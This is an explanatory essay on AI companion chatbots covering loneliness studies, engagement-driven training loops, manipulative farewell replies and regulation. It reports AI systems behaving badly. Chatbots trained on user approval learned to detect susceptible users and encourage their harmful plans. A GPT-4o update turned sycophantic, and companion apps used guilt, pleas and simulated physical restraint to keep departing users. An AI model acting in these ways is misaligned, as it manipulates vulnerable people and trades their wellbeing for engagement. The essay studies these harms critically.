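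Texting with a person may ease loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment with first-year university students, some of whom texted every day with a chatbot designed as an "ideal friend" and some with a randomly chosen student. Loneliness fell only among those texting a person. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, cautions in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* that students have many chances to meet people, and chatbots might be more useful to someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone. A fellow student can also become a friend, so the experiment compared more than the quality of the texts.

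### What surveys add

Surveys reach people who use companions heavily and by choice, but researchers cannot control who uses them. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026) surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI once, and 237 of them also shared chat records. The gap mentioned earlier between companionship in chat logs and in self-reports comes from this study, whose participants were not specifically students. The gap is wide partly because one companionship conversation was enough for a user to count in the logs, while the self-report figure includes only people who chose companionship as their main purpose.

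In the survey, more intensive chatbot use was associated with higher wellbeing, but use for companionship was associated with lower wellbeing. The association with lower wellbeing appeared whether the researchers identified companionship use by people's stated purpose, their descriptions of the relationship or their chat records. It was stronger among people who used chatbots more intensively or confided in them more. This difference is less certain, because it was statistically significant only for the group defined by stated purpose, about 130 people.

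A single survey can't show that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse", though Stanford (2026) presents the study that way. People who already feel bad have more to confide, and the wellbeing score included questions about loneliness and support, on which someone with few friends would score poorly whatever the chatbot did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could run in either direction. They found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, but saw no sign that doing so made up for having fewer close relationships.

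To examine whether chatbot use or loneliness comes first, Dunn and Dunigan Folk surveyed the same adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. According to *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, when people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later tended to feel more emotionally isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

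The evidence for harm in this panel therefore depends on a single question about isolation, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* reports that only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. Even if chatbot use clearly came before an increase in loneliness, that would not prove it was the cause, since a divorce could lead someone to talk to a chatbot in March and also leave them lonelier by July.

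Other observational work is just as mixed. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared the social media posts of companion users with those of similar people, before and after the users started using a companion. The users' posts came to focus more on other people, but also expressed more loneliness and suicidal thinking. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness.

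In experiments, small, assigned amounts of chatbot use have little lasting effect on the average person, while in surveys, people who seek out a chatbot for company tend to be worse off. Both findings could be true if loneliness drives people to chatbots, or if heavy use does harm that a few minutes a day does not. Researchers could test these explanations by asking committed users to give up their companion for a month, choosing at random who stops first, as economists have done with Facebook. They would need to monitor the people who stopped for distress, which would be better evidence about attachment than sadness at the end of a paid study.

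## How training for engagement could strengthen attachment

Kirk and colleagues deliberately made a chatbot warmer in their trial. The fourth step of the argument from voles is that a company could unintentionally make a similar chatbot, because training for engagement rewards whatever brings people back. Companies' own publications show that they train chatbots this way and that people then use them more. Nobody has measured whether people also become more attached, so the conclusion that they do depends on combining several studies.

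### The training loop

The most detailed account comes from Meta, which lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind these characters and state their goal as increasing engagement. Details vary between companies, but the cycle goes roughly like this:

1. Log conversations. The company stores what users wrote, what the chatbot replied and what the users did next.
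2. Choose a signal. This is something measurable that stands in for engagement, such as a thumbs-up, another message within ten minutes or a visit the next day.
3. Train a reward model. This second model learns from the logs to predict the signal for any reply in any conversation.
4. Change the replies. Either the chatbot drafts several replies and the app sends the one with the highest score, or developers adjust the chatbot itself so that high-scoring replies become more likely.
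5. Deploy and compare. Some users, chosen at random, get the new version while others keep the old one. If the new version does better, the company releases it, and its conversations supply the logs for the next round.

Developers need the reward model because they can't calculate how a small change to the chatbot would affect next week's usage. The reward model gives them an instant estimate for each reply.

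If the signal is a visit the next day, developers who adjust the chatbot are trying to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π, π₀), where r(x, y) = P(user returns tomorrow | x, y)

x is the conversation so far, y is the reply, and π is the chatbot's way of choosing replies. E is the average over the chatbot's conversations and replies. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the chatbot has moved from its starting version, π₀, and β sets the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the chatbot could drift towards odd replies that the reward model overrates.

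### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a chatbot has two styles of reply for users who have had a bad day. The plain style offers sympathy and advice. The personal style also says that the chatbot will be thinking of the user and wants to hear how tomorrow goes. Raters score both styles 8 out of 10 for helpfulness, but 40% of users return the day after a plain reply and 44% after a personal one.

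The chatbot starts by using each style half the time. Under the formula above, a round of training multiplies the odds of the personal style by e^(0.04/β). If β is 0.02, that is a factor of about 7.4. If each round starts from the result of the last, the numbers change as follows:

| Round | Replies in the personal style | Users who return next day | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 42.0% | 8 |
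| 1 | 88% | 43.5% | 8 |
| 2 | 98% | 43.9% | 8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 44.0% | 8 |

A difference of four percentage points is enough to make one style almost universal within three rounds. A company that checked only helpfulness would see no change.

The training in this example used only a correlation between a style of reply and a return visit. It needed no model of the brain, and nobody involved had a theory of attachment. Users might return because the chatbot's manner has become rewarding, because they feel they owe it an update, or because the question about tomorrow reminds them. The training would favour the personal style in each case, so a rise in return visits can't show that a company has found the vole's bonding mechanism.

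The correlation might not be causal. Lonely users might prompt the personal style more often and also return more often regardless of style. The reward model could then score that style higher, and training would make the chatbot more personal without bringing anyone back. Only the comparison between randomly chosen groups would reveal the mistake.

The average also doesn't show which users respond to the style. The same four-point increase could come entirely from one in ten users, whose chance of returning doubles from 40% to 80%, while the style has no effect on the rest.

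### What happened when companies did this

Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, published an early version of the method. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, counted a reply as engaging if the user wrote again afterwards, or if the user did not press the button that requests a different reply. They trained reward models on these labels, had the chatbot draft four replies at a time and sent the one with the highest score. The chatbot itself stayed the same. They then followed separate groups of new users for 30 days and compared them with a group whose replies they had not selected:

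| What the reward model predicted | Messages per conversation | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so an increase of 30% would raise a retention rate of 10% to 13%. The second row shows that avoiding replies people disliked hardly lengthened conversations, but it brought back more people than choosing replies that kept them typing. Time spent and loyalty are therefore different targets, and a company could pursue one without the other.

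Meta's results come from a much larger product and a stronger model. After the public launch in July 2024, Nie and colleagues released eight new versions over about nine months and tested each on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with them.

Most of the reward in Meta's training came from paid annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. The team also predicted whether users would write again or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to help select training examples, because rewarding the chatbot for them directly proved too risky. For instance, users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common, so the reward model learned to favour flattery.

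Some of Meta's gains came from the characters working better rather than from emotional pull. They refused fewer harmless requests, wrote fewer long blocks of text and began to send pictures, which raised engagement on its own.

One of the improvements is relevant to bonding, however. On tests in which people mildly provoked the characters, the share of replies that broke a character's description fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. If a user learns to associate comfort with one partner, a character that behaves consistently is a steadier cue for that comfort. But the loop can also make the cue less steady, because each new version can change a companion's manner, and users have grieved over such changes.

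### Why the choice of signal matters

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a second Meta team trained the company's general assistant, Meta AI, on heart reactions. The team chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention. New users' odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher when the share of their messages that earned a heart on the first day was ten percentage points higher. The team trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts, and tested them on real users.

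| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. It also began to say goodbye when users weren't leaving, because users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation and the training therefore rewarded farewells. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

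Training on a signal chosen for its link to retention led a chatbot to end conversations. Training for engagement produces whatever behaviour goes with the chosen signal, and that behaviour may or may not make people attached. Han and colleagues suggest exploring retention itself as a signal in future, but warn that such long-term outcomes are much harder to predict from a single reply.

The three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so this experiment is good evidence that training changed the chatbot's manner. It is weaker evidence about attachment, because a heart takes one tap and the researchers did not ask whether users would miss the chatbot.

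### Training on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what could go wrong if developers trained a chatbot to win its users' approval. Other language models played the users, because the experiment could have harmed real people. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave positive feedback if it encouraged them. The chatbot had already been through ordinary safety training, but within a few rounds of training on this feedback, it was encouraging them.

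The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible and had the rest reward good advice. The chatbot learned to identify the susceptible users from their background descriptions, and it encouraged them while giving sensible advice to everyone else. This is a more extreme version of the one user in ten in the invented example. It is particularly worrying for companion chatbots because the descriptions of susceptible users included being gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

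Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to prevent it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in one it led to subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues designed simulated users that reward a chatbot for harmful encouragement, so the study can't show how many real people would do the same. It does show that a chatbot can learn through training to identify such people if they exist, even when they are rare.

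In a milder case involving real users, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

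OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests gave good results but did not measure flattery, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It released the update on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

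This is the clearest public case of user approval pushing a widely used chatbot in a direction its makers did not intend. But OpenAI rewarded the model for ratings, not return visits, and nobody measured how four days of flattery affected attachment. The episode also isn't a simple explanation for the grief over GPT-4o's later retirement, because OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering version long before. Ayrin had largely stopped using ChatGPT before that version came out.

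### Training, design and users' own choices

Engagement training is only one way a chatbot could become clingy or affectionate. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) also suggest commercial pressure, training text that contains such behavior, and deliberate efforts to make a companion seem to have feelings. They present all of these as hypotheses for others to test.

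Experiments like the one with heart reactions can isolate the effect of training because everything else stays the same. Chai's experiment similarly isolates the effect of selecting replies. Meta's comparisons between successive versions are less informative because a new version could combine new training with a new feature such as pictures.

Users also steer themselves towards companionship. Lindahl (2026) writes in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that many users of general-purpose chatbots turn to them for social and emotional support within days, often without intending to. On companion apps, users choose the character, write its personality and ask for new replies until they get one they like, so a chatbot may be affectionate simply because its user asked for that.

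A company that trains its chatbot on raw conversation logs would learn mostly from its heaviest users, because someone who sends 200 messages a day leaves far more data than someone who sends two. To reduce this kind of imbalance, Nie and colleagues took steps such as limiting any one character to 3% of the training conversations. They also found that a common way of selecting difficult conversations would have included four times too many role-play and romantic ones. A company that didn't check for such imbalances could unintentionally make its chatbot more romantic for everyone.

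### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

A chatbot's reply to a goodbye is a good place to look for the effects of engagement training, because the user wants to leave and the company wants more use. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had GPT-4o play a user who said goodbye after four exchanges, and collected 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was manipulative.

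| App | Manipulative replies | Carried advertising |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The researchers' headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation; the rate across all six apps was 31%. Some readers would put the rate lower, because the most common type of reply suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which friends also say to each other. Other replies, such as those in which the character grabbed the user's arm, are harder to excuse.

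The audit doesn't show whether these replies came from training or from developers' instructions. Chai had the lowest rate of such replies among the five commercial companions, even though it had published a method that favours replies people answer, which should reward a plea to stay. This counts against a simple link between engagement training and these replies, but Chai's methods may have changed since 2023, and the apps offer different characters.

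To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye, and then leave or stay as they wished. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
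|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one did. The increase was large in relative terms but was less than a minute and a half, and the experiment did not test whether anyone came back the next day. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of users said again that they were leaving.

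If a reward model predicts only whether the user will write again, a reply like "You can't stop me" counts the same as a message from someone enjoying the conversation, because the logs record each as another message.

### The urge to look after a companion

De Freitas attributes the pull of pleading replies to the user's wish to look after someone in need. Attachment theorists distinguish the caregiving system behind this wish from the attachment system, which makes people seek comfort when they themselves are upset.

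The caregiving explanation differs from the conditioned-reward account of vole bonding because a person can feel responsible for someone whose company they don't enjoy. The two accounts overlap in that relief from guilt can also be a reward. But caregiving could explain why someone keeps returning to a companion that no longer gives them pleasure. Voles also comfort a stressed partner, though the experiments on partner preference don't test what that contributes to the bond.

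There is some evidence that users feel an urge to care for their companions. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who felt guilt and shame at the idea of deleting their companion or leaving it idle. One wrote on Reddit that he worried about what would become of his companion if he could no longer talk to her. In the 1990s, children were upset when their Tamagotchis, pocket-sized digital pets, died of neglect. Tamagotchis ran on a simple script, so a product can arouse the urge to care without any engagement training.

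But the urge doesn't always increase use. The Reddit user had not spoken to his companion in the day or so since he started worrying, because he found it hard to face her.

The goodbye experiment gives the caregiving account little support. The plea of need should have been the most effective reply, but it kept people for the shortest time of the five. Guilt did not explain the effect of any reply. De Freitas and colleagues found better evidence for two other feelings:

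- Curiosity explained why people stayed after the hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hint made them more curious but did not make them expect to enjoy continuing. It worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15.
- Anger helped to explain why people sent more messages and words after all five replies, though not why they stayed longer. Some wrote back to complain or to correct the chatbot.

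Politeness probably contributed too. Of the people who kept writing after the plea, 54% replied politely, and one told the chatbot to take care of itself. None of these explanations is certain, because the researchers measured people's feelings rather than controlling them.

The experiment was also a poor test of caregiving in an established relationship, because people who have known a chatbot for 15 minutes have little reason to feel responsible for it. De Freitas predicts that pleas will work better on users who are already attached. Researchers could test this by giving people a warm or cold chatbot for a month and then varying how it responds to their last goodbye. Caregiving would look like a more plausible explanation if the plea kept the warm group talking for much longer, but not if curiosity still worked best.

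He makes another untested prediction, that users who feel responsible for a companion chatbot will have less contact with other people, even after researchers account for how much comfort they get from it. He thinks these users give the chatbot care that would otherwise have gone to a friend or relative.

### Reasons to doubt that companies will train for attachment

Too much emotion can drive people away. Pleas and physical restraint made people much more inclined to quit, and in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked at moderate warmth. Meta had a similar result with version 12 of its model. The reward model strongly preferred this version's replies to the previous version's, but active users engaged with it 2.9% less. Version 12 used far too many emojis, among other faults, and Nie and colleagues concluded that they had pushed the training too far.

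This limits crude manipulation but is less reassuring about the loop as a whole. Meta noticed the drop in engagement, corrected it and then released more engaging versions. A company that keeps testing on users will tend to discard what repels them. If moderate warmth produces the most attachment and the most use, repeated testing could lead a company to that level of warmth. Some tactics may not repel anyone, since the hint about one more thing kept people longest and did not make them more inclined to quit.

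A second objection is that longer use doesn't always bring in more money. An app that sells advertising earns more when people spend longer on it, but a subscriber usually pays the same fee however much they chat, and the company pays for the computing power behind every reply. The ideal subscriber might therefore be someone who is satisfied and renews every month but doesn't talk for five hours a day. The audit fits this idea only loosely. The two apps with the most manipulative replies carried advertising, but so did Chai, and six apps are too few to show a pattern.

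Subscriptions weaken a company's incentive to maximise the time users spend chatting, but they don't remove its incentive to encourage attachment, because a person who would grieve for a companion is unlikely to cancel. Satisfaction and attachment both lead to renewals, so a company that looks only at renewals can't tell which it has produced.

Some companies also deny that they try to increase the time people spend with their products. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it did not judge ChatGPT's success by time or clicks, but did look at whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. The denial may well be sincere. However, return visits are the signal in the invented example, where they were enough to make one style of reply almost universal. Meta's researchers state openly that they optimise for engagement.

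The companies could settle much of this themselves, because they already assign users at random to different versions of a chatbot and count how often those users return. They could test the fourth step directly by training two versions that differ only in whether the chatbot is rewarded for return visits, then asking each version's users a few months later how they would feel about losing the chatbot.

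## What designers, testers and lawmakers can act on

Most proposals for making companion chatbots safer would still make sense if the comparison with voles turned out to be wrong. If messages pleading with users not to leave make them stay longer, a designer can remove those messages without knowing how they affect the nucleus accumbens. Proposals to regulate companion chatbots like gambling need more evidence, and a few others depend on the vole comparison being right.

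| Measure | What it assumes | Possible cost to users who benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove guilt appeals at goodbye | Such replies delay people who want to leave | Tamer role-play |
| Measure wellbeing after several weeks | Ratings after one session miss later effects | Slower improvements and more personal questions |
| Report separation distress in trials | Design affects how much people miss a chatbot | Colder chatbots, if companies try to lower the score |
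| Restrict access or hours, as for addictive products | Many users can't control their use and it harms them | Less comfort for people with few alternatives |
| Make each companion less distinctive | Reward from one recognisable partner builds the bond | Loss of the companion they know |

### Letting people leave

De Freitas suggests asking whether each feature supports the user or makes it harder to leave. He would keep constant availability, validation and empathetic replies, and remove simulated distress, guilt appeals and talk of physical restraint. Keeping validation is questionable, because chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained to win users' approval learned to encourage susceptible users' harmful plans.

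Before each release, a company could check for manipulative farewells by having simulated users say goodbye while a second model flags replies that plead or accuse. The test would have to be large. The goodbye audit found no manipulative replies among 200 from the wellbeing app Flourish, but an app that responds manipulatively to 1.5% of goodbyes would also show none in a test of that size about one time in 20. With a million goodbyes a day, that app would send 15,000 manipulative replies daily.

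There is a good case for removing these replies, because a randomised experiment showed that they delay people who are trying to leave. The delays were short, though, and nobody has measured lasting harm. Companies would probably lose little, since the replies also made people more inclined to quit using the chatbot. But a ban on guilt appeals would miss the most effective tactic, which is hinting that the chatbot has one more thing to say. Requiring chatbots to accept the first goodbye would be better. China's draft rules of December 2025 took roughly this approach by barring providers from obstructing users who want to leave. Some people enjoy a character who sulks when they go, and a setting that is off by default would let them keep it.

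### Testing for weeks instead of minutes

Early users liked the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots improved people's mood after a conversation but not their emotional health after a month. A company that wants to know whether a new version is good for people should therefore assign it to users at random and ask them about mood, loneliness and social contact several weeks later.

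These trials would need many participants, because an average can hide harm to a minority. Suppose a new version lowers wellbeing by half a standard deviation for one user in ten and doesn't affect the rest. The average falls by only 0.05 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. That is six times the size of Kirk's trial but a tiny fraction of a popular app's users. Companies should also report results for the heaviest users separately.

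The same trials could report separation distress, which Kirk and colleagues showed depends partly on the chatbot's warmth. But regulators should be wary of setting a maximum level, because people also miss good friends, and a company could meet the limit by making its chatbot dull. Distress is more worrying in someone who has tried and failed to cut back, or who is seeing less of other people, so trials should report these outcomes together.

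Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University hope to detect some problems before people are exposed to them. According to Lindahl, they are developing conversations between chatbots and simulated users to study how a relationship changes over time. They are also reading court documents from cases of alleged harm, since most conversations with chatbots are private. Simulations can show how a chatbot responds to a user who grows more dependent, but not whether a person would become attached to it. Court cases overrepresent the worst outcomes.

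The team might eventually warn users about an unhealthy conversation or change how the chatbot responds. If the responses suddenly became colder, an attached user could feel rejected, as some Replika users did. Telling the user what changed and why would at least save them from having to guess.

### Treating companions like addictive products

Gambling laws often combine age limits, warnings, spending limits and a register on which people can ban themselves. Laws on companion chatbots could similarly require adults-only access, a daily cap on use and a way for users to lock themselves out. Lawmakers regulated gambling without brain scans and could do the same here, but they would need to know how many users can't cut back, how much harm this does and whether the product causes it. The evidence so far is thin, and the review by Impram, Szabo and their colleagues did not find that it established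 a distinct addiction. A warning that companions "hijack the bonding pathway" would need even more evidence, because nobody has measured that pathway in people using their own companion.

Addiction and attachment also need different responses. Someone addicted to cigarettes usually benefits when the supply ends, but someone attached to a companion chatbot may be hurt most by its sudden removal. A user could be both addicted and attached, which is a reason to prefer gradual limits that the user helps set.

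Designers who erase a companion's memory every week, or keep changing its name and voice, could distress users without preventing attachment. If the vole account applied to chatbots, these measures might weaken the bond by separating the reward from one recognisable partner. But memory had little effect on attachment in Kirk's trial, and users have grieved when a companion's manner changed.

Under the vole account, daily caps also seem to delay attachment without preventing it. In the earlier invented example, a chatbot that comforted someone five times a day reached 95% of its maximum value in 30 days. With half as many comforting conversations, the chatbot's value would be at 78% after 30 days and would reach 95% after 60. A cap might still be worthwhile because it leaves time for sleep and friends.

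### Autonomy, comfort and paternalism

Many users would object that adults are entitled to choose their own relationships, even odd ones. The state doesn't restrict romance novels or tell a widow to stop talking to her husband's photograph. For someone isolated or housebound, the realistic alternative to a companion chatbot may be no company at all. Knox and colleagues, who write mostly about harms, note that even simple voice agents can help autistic adolescents and people with limited mobility. De Freitas argues that attachment can be beneficial and that society shouldn't try to prevent it.

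*New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026), a Beijing Review article, describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun who has spoken to her smart speaker every day for two years. She asks it about the weather and thanks it for the answer. She also asks her phone's assistant whether she can eat sweet potatoes with diabetes. A rule that treated daily use as a warning sign would flag her, though nothing she does here suggests harm.

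Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument in August 2025. He wrote that relying heavily on ChatGPT could be fine if it helped people towards their own goals, but bad if they wanted to use it less and felt unable to. Knox and colleagues make the same distinction using the example of a smoker who is trying to quit. Giving him a cigarette satisfies his immediate desire but works against his goal of quitting.

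Given this distinction, the autonomy argument is a strong objection to compulsory caps for adults, especially since four weeks with a warm chatbot did no measurable harm on average. It gives little reason to allow guilt appeals, which interfere with a choice the user has already made. It also supports letting people set their own limits and making those limits hard to undo late at night.

The argument that companion chatbots comfort people is sound but easy to overstate. They relieve loneliness for a while, but there is about as little evidence of lasting benefit as of lasting harm. Both arguments apply less well to children, whose choices the law already restricts in many other areas.

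### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main American laws on companion chatbots deal with disclosure, children and suicide. China's rules also address dependence directly.

| | Dependence | Engagement | Time of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No rule | No rule | Break reminder every three hours for known minors |
| New York | No rule | No rule | Reminder every three hours that the companion isn't human |
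| China | Providers may not aim to induce it | No direct rule on engagement measures, but limits on service goals and pandering | Reminder after two hours |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Inquiry into harmful effects | Inquiry into how companies profit from it | No rule |

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it may reach some general-purpose assistants. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. They must also have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. They must give users they know to be minors a notice at least every three hours that "reminds the user to take a break". People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Most of these duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according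 to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, and annual reports to the state begin in July 2027.

A legislative analysis, *Senate Third Reading* (2025), describes the bill as a response to "emotional manipulation risks", but the enacted law doesn't prohibit chatbots from appealing to users' guilt or regulate training them for engagement. The California Legislature considered stricter provisions but left them out of the final law. An earlier version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The Legislature also considered regular independent audits and a count of how often a chatbot brought up suicide with a user.

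On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which came closer to regulating the training objective. The bill would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably do certain kinds of harm, including putting engagement ahead of safety. Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban for minors.

New York's law took effect in November 2025. It defines a companion partly by features that could build attachment, such as remembering past conversations to encourage further engagement and asking unprompted questions about feelings, but it doesn't restrict those features. Operators must be able to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell users of all ages that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that.

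These reminders would help someone who has mistaken a chatbot for a person, but they are less likely to help someone like Ayrin, who fell in love with her companion even though she had written his instructions herself.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft of China's rules as targeting addiction and other psychological harms. Five government bodies published the final version on 10 April 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*), and it took effect on 15 July. The rules cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude tools for work, study and customer service (Xinhua, *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots*, 2026). Providers must give a reminder to anyone who uses a service for more than two hours without a break, and must intervene with a pop-up if someone shows signs of dependence.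 A separate provision bans virtual romantic partners and relatives for minors (Sixth Tone, *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, 2026).

The provision most relevant to training bars providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). The article also reports a ban on content that panders excessively to users, induces emotional dependence or damages their real relationships.

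A rule about goals is easy to satisfy, because a company that trains its chatbot to bring people back can sincerely say that it wants to be useful, even if the training favours replies that make people dependent. The ban on content is more promising because it concerns what the chatbot does, but to enforce it regulators would need a way to show that a kind of reply induces dependence, such as a randomised comparison lasting several weeks. They could also require companies to disclose which signals they train on, which would address the training objective directly without banning any particular signal.

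American regulators have asked about those incentives but not regulated them. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they "monetize user engagement" and test their companion chatbots for harm, particularly to children. The commission issued the orders under its power to study industries, so they don't require any company to change how it trains a chatbot.

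### When a companion closes

Laws against dependence can lead companies to withdraw companions. ByteDance and Alibaba both removed user-made companions from their apps before China's rules took effect, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Li lost Scaramouche this way. If ties like hers are real attachments, the rules hurt some of the attached users they were meant to protect. Lawmakers could reduce this harm by applying new limits to new companions first and giving existing users time to taper off.

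Companies also close or fail. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would shut the platform down without a suitable bid. The service kept running in the meantime, and the company reminded users that they could export or delete their data, linked to sources of support and said it intended to notify subscribers before changing paid features. Replika's users had no such warning in 2023, but Character.AI's users still waited seven weeks to learn whether anyone would take over their characters.

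They had little say in the outcome. The court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which the company posted on 5 November, gave people until 18 November to object to the sale in writing, under the bankruptcy rules, with a court in Delaware.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for Character.ai's platform, including its AI models, with a bid of over $32 million, the company announced on 2 December (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney will pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Adult users are to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but under-18s' accounts will not transfer. The court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

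Before Character.AI's bankruptcy auction, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the proposed terms, under which the buyer would not have had to follow the company's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. Character.AI had more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The winning bidder was a company less than three weeks old. A judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder, and Character.AI named the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Character.AI responds that the buyer wants to run the platform, not trade in data, and will maintain its privacy standards.

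Privacy and continuity conflict. The chats contain some of the most intimate things people have typed, but a companion that loses them will no longer remember its user. The fairest solution would be to let each adult choose whether to transfer the history, take a copy and delete the rest, or delete everything. Leaving minors' accounts out of the transfer protects their privacy, but a 17-year-old could lose characters she has known for years, so she should at least get notice and a copy. She may already have lost much of the relationship, because Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025 (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

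Even if users keep their history, the new owner will be free to retrain the models, and a familiar character could come back with a different manner. In the personal blog post *You can't rent continuity*, EshAlora (2026) argues that companion services sell a promise of constancy that no company can keep. That seems right for a companion that runs only on a company's servers.

Advance notice is the simplest way to soften a chatbot's shutdown, but there is little evidence on how much it helps. It could prolong users' dread, or give the company a few last weeks to sell them upgrades while they are frightened. A bankrupt company may be unable to pay for a notice period, so regulators who want one might have to require companies to set money aside for it.

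Gradual change would work better for updates than for closures. If users give up on a companion when several of its important features change at once, a company could change them one at a time and keep the old version available in the meantime. Running two versions costs money, and some changes are urgent. For example, OpenAI was right to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o quickly, even if some people preferred it.

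How much an export helps depends on how well the copy works. A chat log preserves the memories and a character description preserves some of the personality, but the company usually keeps the model that used them to write replies. That may be why Chen's rebuilt companion disappointed her. A useful export would include the character's instructions and stored memories in a format other services can read. Some people may find it harder to move on if they have a copy, so companies should offer one without pressing users to take it.

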